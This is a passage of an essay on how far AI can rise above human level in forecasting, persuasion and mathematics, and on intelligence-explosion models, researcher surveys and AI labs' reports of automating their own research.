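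*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a similar objection. In its example, the company's forecasters ignored exciting news about the US central bank and were right, whereas an AI that follows markets would have shifted its forecast with them. Good Judgment has not found language models equal to its own forecasters in work for clients, but it admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

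Judging by the margin of error in the spring results, the Pros' and the bots' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, which is the difference between giving 60% and 50% to what actually happened. If both teams had drawn everything possible from the same evidence, their forecasts would have been identical. So at least one team fell short of the best possible forecasts, but perhaps not by much. If the best possible forecast in that example was 55%, each team's error would have raised its expected Brier score by only about 1%.

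A gap that small is very hard to detect. If every event has a true probability of 70%, a team that always says 70% is better than one that always says 80%, but chance causes so much variation in the scores that it would take about 340 such questions to be reasonably sure. The Pros and bots had 99 scored questions in common in the spring, so they could have tied even if one side were clearly better. Many of those questions were also about things like petrol prices or car deliveries, not the geopolitical events in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

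In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala accepts that predictability has limits, as the weather shows, but argues that people aren't necessarily near them. Tetlock's superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Sotala also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can use thousands of variables.

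The superforecasters' record can support either side, though. They worked on many questions for a few hours a day, so they probably didn't consider far more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that considering modestly more factors can greatly improve accuracy. If so, the easiest gains may come early, and a simulation with thousands of variables might be only slightly more accurate than a good team.

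The bots will probably pull ahead of people, since their known faults look fixable and they can read far more. But the lead may be too small to detect in a contest with a hundred questions. In that case, Alexander would be right that the ceiling is above the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that AI can't do meaningfully better. The larger benefit might be lower cost, because an organisation could ask for thousands of forecasts that it could never afford to buy from people.

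### Persuasion

Making language models larger brings diminishing returns in persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models for *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025). The largest had thousands of times as many weights as the smallest. Each model wrote short messages about American political issues, and the researchers measured how much the messages changed the opinions of nearly 26,000 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

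Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The leading models already did both almost perfectly, so they had little left to gain from improving at either. The result applies to a single written message, where the reader can't ask questions or raise objections.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about politics. Each tenfold increase in training computation increased the shift in people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points. At that rate, a millionfold increase would add less than ten points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence,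 but the models that did this best also made more false claims.

So persuasion had not reached its limit, but using a larger model was an inefficient way to improve it. Producing many relevant claims within seconds is also an advantage of speed, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't count persuasion among the tasks where speed is decisive.

None of this tests their prediction directly, because people risk nothing by telling a researcher they have changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests measured only what people said they believed, and others measured whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so even the donation tests are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

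Experiments on elections, where the stakes are higher, have also mostly measured opinions rather than votes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved opposing voters' self-reported support by about ten points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and by about four in the United States.

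In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A human or a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the model's advice more often than the humans', and they earned less when the model steered them towards wrong answers.

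This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The people answering the quiz didn't know the advice was bad for them and stood to lose very little. The human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than experienced salespeople or con artists, so the experiment can't show whether AI has passed the best humans.

Persuasion also has a limit that depends on the listener. Someone who already agrees can't be moved much further, and someone with a strong reason to refuse may do so however good the argument is. A more capable system might find an approach that works on that person, but nobody has a formula for perfect persuasion, so we can't calculate how much more improvement is possible.

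### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has surpassed what the best people had achieved in decades of work, and the results of 2026 show no sign of a ceiling. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Their combined working time was 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

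People disagree about how much of this was the machines' own work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the main idea came from people, the 88 hours would mostly show how quickly a huge team of machines can carry out a promising plan. That speed would still be valuable, but the result would be weaker evidence that machines can find such plans themselves.

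Human guidance also played a part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof went well beyond anything people had managed without AI in 167 years of work on the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably describe it as an achievement by a person with a powerful tool, but earlier generations of mathematicians also had computers, and this machine was much more capable.

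Other cases had less human involvement. As *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) explains, an internal Claude model found the core of the company's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis without any human input. The machines' success also does not come only from trying every possibility. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

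Large numbers of agents are so useful here partly because the work is easy to check. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, far more than a person could read, but Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Within five days, there was a version with 76,000 lines.

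Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is 63%, and a second group of 10,000 raises it to 86%. Returns on a single problem diminish, but the first group is well worth running if the problem is important enough. This works because a computer can check the proofs and discard the failures. Otherwise, someone would have to guess which of 10,000 supposed proofs was right.

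Forecasters can't filter their answers like this, because nobody knows which forecast is best until the event happens. In the spring contest, combining more than about ten bots made the team less accurate. In the summer, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the Pros, while a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with them. The larger team did worse partly because it included weaker bots, so the result doesn't show what adding more copies of the best bot would do. Still, averaging can let bad forecasts outweigh an excellent one, whereas one excellent answer can be enough in mathematics even if all the others are wrong.

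Nobody can yet plot returns in mathematics as they can in chess. The companies announced their successes without a full count of the problems the same systems failed to solve, and there is no unit for measuring how much harder the Riemann hypothesis was than the Jacobian conjecture. Experts also disagree about how soon P versus NP will be solved. In a November 2026 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson expected a proof before long that P and NP differ. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow saw no good approach and did not expect to live to see one.

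Mathematics as a whole has no equivalent of perfect play. Logicians have proved that no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, so there will always be harder theorems to prove, though each extra dollar spent on computing power might bring fewer important results.

### What decides where a field saturates

In each of these fields, the task itself limits how good performance can get. Perfect play in checkers can't be improved on, election results depend partly on chance, and listeners can refuse to be persuaded. How close people get to the limit depends on how much thinking is useful for the task and how much of it they have time to do. It would therefore be odd for AI either to level off at the human level in every field or to far surpass people in every field.

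Reliable feedback that is easy to get, as in Go and mathematics, helps AI approach the best possible performance quickly. An election forecaster may wait months for a single yes-or-no result, which can be misleading because unlikely things sometimes happen. More computing power can't shorten that wait, though it can help a system learn from past elections.

We can sometimes tell that better performance than the human level is possible before AI reaches that level. Chess players make better moves when they have hours to think than when they have minutes, and forecasters do better in teams than alone. In both cases, more thinking still improves the result, so a machine that can do more of it could do better than people.

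If experts stop improving even when they have more time and more colleagues, it is less safe to infer that a machine would stop there too. The remaining error may come from chance or missing evidence, which would also limit a machine, but the experts may instead be missing an idea. In 2025, another year of work on the Riemann hypothesis by the world's best mathematicians would probably have seemed likely to achieve very little, even though there was a proof to be found.

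## Forecasting models and expert estimates of the room above human level

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much AI could improve through ideas that today's experts haven't discovered. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) asked how far AI software could improve without any increase in hardware before reaching its *effective limits*. Some limit must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator reason like a leading scientist.

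The estimate measures the distance to the limit in training efficiency, which rises by one order of magnitude when a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation. An improvement of ten orders of magnitude therefore multiplies effective compute by ten billion, but it doesn't make a system ten billion times as intelligent.

### Learning better than a person

Davidson and Houlden use the efficiency of human learning as their baseline. They assume that a brain does about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, which matches Carlsmith's middle estimate applied to 30 years. They then list seven ways to learn more efficiently and guess the multiplier for each.

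| Source of improvement | Why there may be room | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | A lifetime is too short to make full use of the brain's synapses | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only part of each day learning things that help them in their work | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | Few lessons are as clear as an outstanding teacher could make them | 3 to 300 times |
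| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | Signals are slow, synapses adjust using only local information, and one part of the brain can't reuse another part's connection strengths | 3 to 100 times |
| Human variation | Nobody has all the genetic variants that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and a genome holds only about a billion bits | 3 to 30 times |
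| Better coordination | People have to cooperate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states directly | 3 to 10 times |

The lowest guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the highest to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they narrowed the range to 4 to 10.

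They don't work out how much of this comes from escaping biological limits, but we can make a rough division. The amount of data, the brain's physical constraints and coordination through language are the factors most closely tied to having a body. Together they give a gain of between 90-fold and 100-million-fold, or about 2 to 8 orders of magnitude. The other four factors give about 2 to 6 orders. Some factors could go in either group. For example, an AI doesn't need to spend time cooking, so part of the gain from more relevant data also comes from escaping biology.

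The range for the amount of data is the widest, and its upper end is probably too high. That upper end comes from applying Hoffmann's scaling law to the brain and counting each second of life as one token. On that assumption, a network with about 330 million weights, trained on about 7 billion tokens, would do as well as a brain with about 46,000 times less computation. A network like that can barely write a coherent paragraph, so the assumption must be badly wrong. If each second counts as a thousand tokens instead, the network would need only about 150 times less computation than the brain, and the upper end of the range for escaping biological limits would fall from 8 orders of magnitude to about 5.

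Multiplying all the lowest guesses together, or all the highest, also exaggerates the uncertainty if the seven factors are independent, because they are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. If each guess follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the ranges all have the same confidence level, the total at that level is between about 6.5 and 11.4 orders of magnitude. But the guesses may not be independent, since someone who is too optimistic about one kind of improvement may be too optimistic about the others.

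Critics have mostly objected to the guesses themselves. One asked why better data might make learning 300 times more efficient but not 3,000 or 3 million times, when physics hardly restricts the answer. Davidson agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that the true uncertainty was wider than the paper's. The estimates for several factors were guesses from knowledgeable people, which others then reviewed. Davidson still thought the exercise was informative because it found several large gains beyond the brain, when it might have found none.

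This reply supports the existence of a gap more strongly than it supports any estimate of its size, because a list of possible improvements can show that there is room above the human level but may be incomplete. Davidson also chose the cap of 10 orders of magnitude by judgement rather than calculation. When a reader pointed out that the highest guesses multiply to 14 orders, not the 12 the paper had first stated, Davidson corrected the total but kept the cap.

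Even if the range is right, we need a scaling law to know how much the extra computation would improve performance. In Hoffmann's formula, each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the reducible error. Four more orders of magnitude would then leave about 25% of that error, and ten would leave about 3%. At 3%, a network would have almost nothing left to gain in predicting text, though it might still improve a lot at tasks where a single mistake causes failure.

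### How a limit slows progress

Davidson and Houlden also modelled how quickly AI could approach the limit if it took over AI research. They imagined replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple economic model, this 900-fold increase in thinking makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. The extra speed contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra copies a factor of 2.8. Both factors are well below 30 because all the researchers need computers for experiments, and the copies add less because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Their cautious estimate is that progress would be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

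In this model, Davidson and Houlden assumed, without measuring it, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%. Their figure is one answer to a question Genewein and colleagues left open, how much near-identical copies would add.

What happens after the initial jump depends on a return parameter, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research that has gone into it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 78% more research. But better software also means more and better AI researchers, so the workforce has doubled too, and the next doubling can come sooner even though it is harder. The time it takes is

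next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p measures how well researchers work in parallel, and is about 0.3. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

To account for the limit, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero there. The table shows the effect with their median values. Distance is on a logarithmic scale, so halfway through 10 orders of magnitude means 5 orders.

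| Share of the distance covered | r | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 17% | 1.0 | The same |
| 50% | 0.6 | 15% longer |
| 75% | 0.3 | 62% longer |
| 90% | 0.12 | 4.6 times as long |

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that the first AI able to do all AI research will be 11 orders of magnitude below the limit. Progress would therefore start to slow after only about 2 of those orders. The distance is longer than the gap above human learning because they expect such an AI to learn less efficiently than a person at first. If r started at 2.4 instead, acceleration would continue for more than half the distance. They acknowledge that the steady fall in r is an assumption. Returns might collapse far from the limit, or hold up until software has almost reached it.

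The starting value of r is uncertain too. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's measurement that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They doubled this figure because efficient training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of computers for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to bigger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen by the time AI took over the research. Their range runs from 0.4, at which progress would slow down from the outset, to 3.6, at which it would accelerate most of the way to the limit.

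With these inputs, they estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of compressing ten years into one. Davidson later raised the highest estimate for the gap above human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points. The distance to the limit mainly affects how long rapid progress can last, because other obstacles usually end a short burst before it reaches the limit.

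The model assumes that capability keeps rising above the human level, with each doubling of effective compute improving it by as much as in recent years, so its results aren't evidence that this will happen. To compare better researchers with more researchers, Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of effective compute as equivalent to two doublings of the number of copies. They base this on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which includes minds far more capable than ours. If extra ability became less useful for research above the human level, r would fall sooner than in the table.

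They also cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute could allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each more capable and thinking four times as fast. The gap between one of these systems and a top human expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If this guess is right, individual systems would be well above the human level, but much of the gain would come from their number.

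Ord points out that many recent models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. He regards them as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI researchers could choose to make their successors cleverer whenever that was the better option. He also shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. Training runs now take months, and there is a limit to how short they can get. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which researchers use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed.

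### Harder ideas and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that progress could accelerate for long enough to produce AI many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the rest are warier and live in deeper water, so each catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

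Thorstad's main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end this took 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad argues that better researchers wouldn't solve the problem, because the ideas that remain are harder to find.

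Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of about 5 for computer chips, because the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. If the chips had done the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated greatly. Progress stayed steady because people did the research, and their number grew slowly.

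Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad is right that difficulty compounds over many rounds of improvement, but in Davidson and Houlden's model the number of researchers compounds too. Acceleration begins only if r is above 1, and their evidence can't settle whether it is. One adjustment, based on the difference between two measurements of image-recognition software, alone lowers r from 3 to 1.7.

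A wider comparison gives Thorstad some support. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a study of many kinds of algorithm over several decades. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithms had hardly improved, though some of these may already have been close to the best possible. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Language models have been among the faster improvers, with training efficiency doubling about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but their progress might slow.

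Thorstad also expects bottlenecks because, as in Amdahl's law, the steps that researchers can't speed up limit the pace of the whole process. Experiments are an obvious candidate, because AI researchers need computers to test ideas. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which people working in AI estimated that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. That suggests that having less computation would slow research only moderately, but the estimate is a guess, and each researcher in the model would have to manage with far less than a tenth.

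Thorstad's claim that performance grows much more slowly than computing power is less convincing. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has led to roughly linear gains. But a linear rise in Elo rating means an exponential rise in playing strength, and a linear rise in how many days ahead forecasters can predict the weather requires exponentially more precise measurements. Linear gains on such scales may therefore be large achievements, and they don't mean that progress is about to stop.

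A limit on the pace of progress doesn't limit how far it can go. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. But returns would still have continued far above the human level. Even if all of Thorstad's arguments are right, digital systems might reach the levels predicted in the most dramatic forecasts, only decades later.

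The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden expect acceleration to fade, and think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach. Thorstad argues mainly against growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, answers critics partly by separating weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety.

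### What AI companies report

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so their progress should show whether the feedback loop has started. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

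A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, although it usually suggests AI that builds them alone.

Anthropic reports a faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge their own share of the work. The company's August risk report described a more modest effect on speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports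 that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

These reports are more compatible than they look. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. At 12%, roughly the share of code changes at Google DeepMind that needed no human contribution, the gain would be at most 14%, which would be easy to miss in a noisy trend. At 90%, research would be ten times as fast. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence of how much full automation would speed up research.

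The growing difficulty of finding new ideas may also explain why progress isn't accelerating, even if AI is a major factor in it. Chip companies needed 18 times as much research to keep progressing at the same pace. If AI research is also getting harder, AI may be supplying the extra work needed to prevent a slowdown. To test this, a company would have to publish its research effort as well as its results, and separate AI's contribution from that of new hardware.

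Benchmarks can't fill this gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, and Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

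### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers what would happen after machines reached human level, which they define as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Thorstad's 2022 draft of *Against the singularity hypothesis* reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of machines reaching human level.

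In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the median probability was again 10% for two years and 60% for thirty years. So most of these researchers thought AI would probably go far beyond the human level, but few expected it to happen almost immediately.

Those answers are less useful than they seem because the question defined "vastly better than humans at all professions" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that did every job exactly as well as a person for a thousandth of the price would qualify. A respondent could therefore be right to answer yes even if capability stopped rising at the human level.

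Another question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), comes closer to Davidson and Houlden's model. The survey had 2,778 participants, though not all of them received every question. Respondents judged how likely it was that the following argument was broadly correct: if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Their answers varied too widely for the average to describe a consensus. A little over half gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, while nearly a quarter put the chance at 20% or less and about a tenth put it above 80%.

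Small changes in wording can also change the answers greatly. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The five AI researchers whose views Davidson and Houlden used estimated that full automation would speed up AI progress by an average of 5 times when asked directly, but 14 times when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately.

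All three large surveys took place before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so researchers might answer differently now. But newer answers would have some of the same weaknesses. AI researchers know a lot about current systems, but none has seen a mind far above the human level. They may also base their opinions on the same scaling laws and arguments as everyone else, which would make thousands of similar answers much less informative than thousands of independent ones. Only about one in six of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and those with strong views about superintelligence may have been the most likely to do so.

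Questions about technological progress are harder still, because they involve real-world results as well as capability. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it quite plausible that AI would quickly far surpass human experts once it automated AI research, but notes that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build, even for a very large number of excellent AI workers. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take one there and gunpowder could not. Someone could make similar calculations for self-copying space probes or molecular machines, with explicit assumptions about the AI workers' number, speed of thought and equipment. Without such calculations, a researcher who predicts tenfold faster progress has to guess both how capable AI could become and how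 much of the delay in developing technologies comes from a lack of capability.
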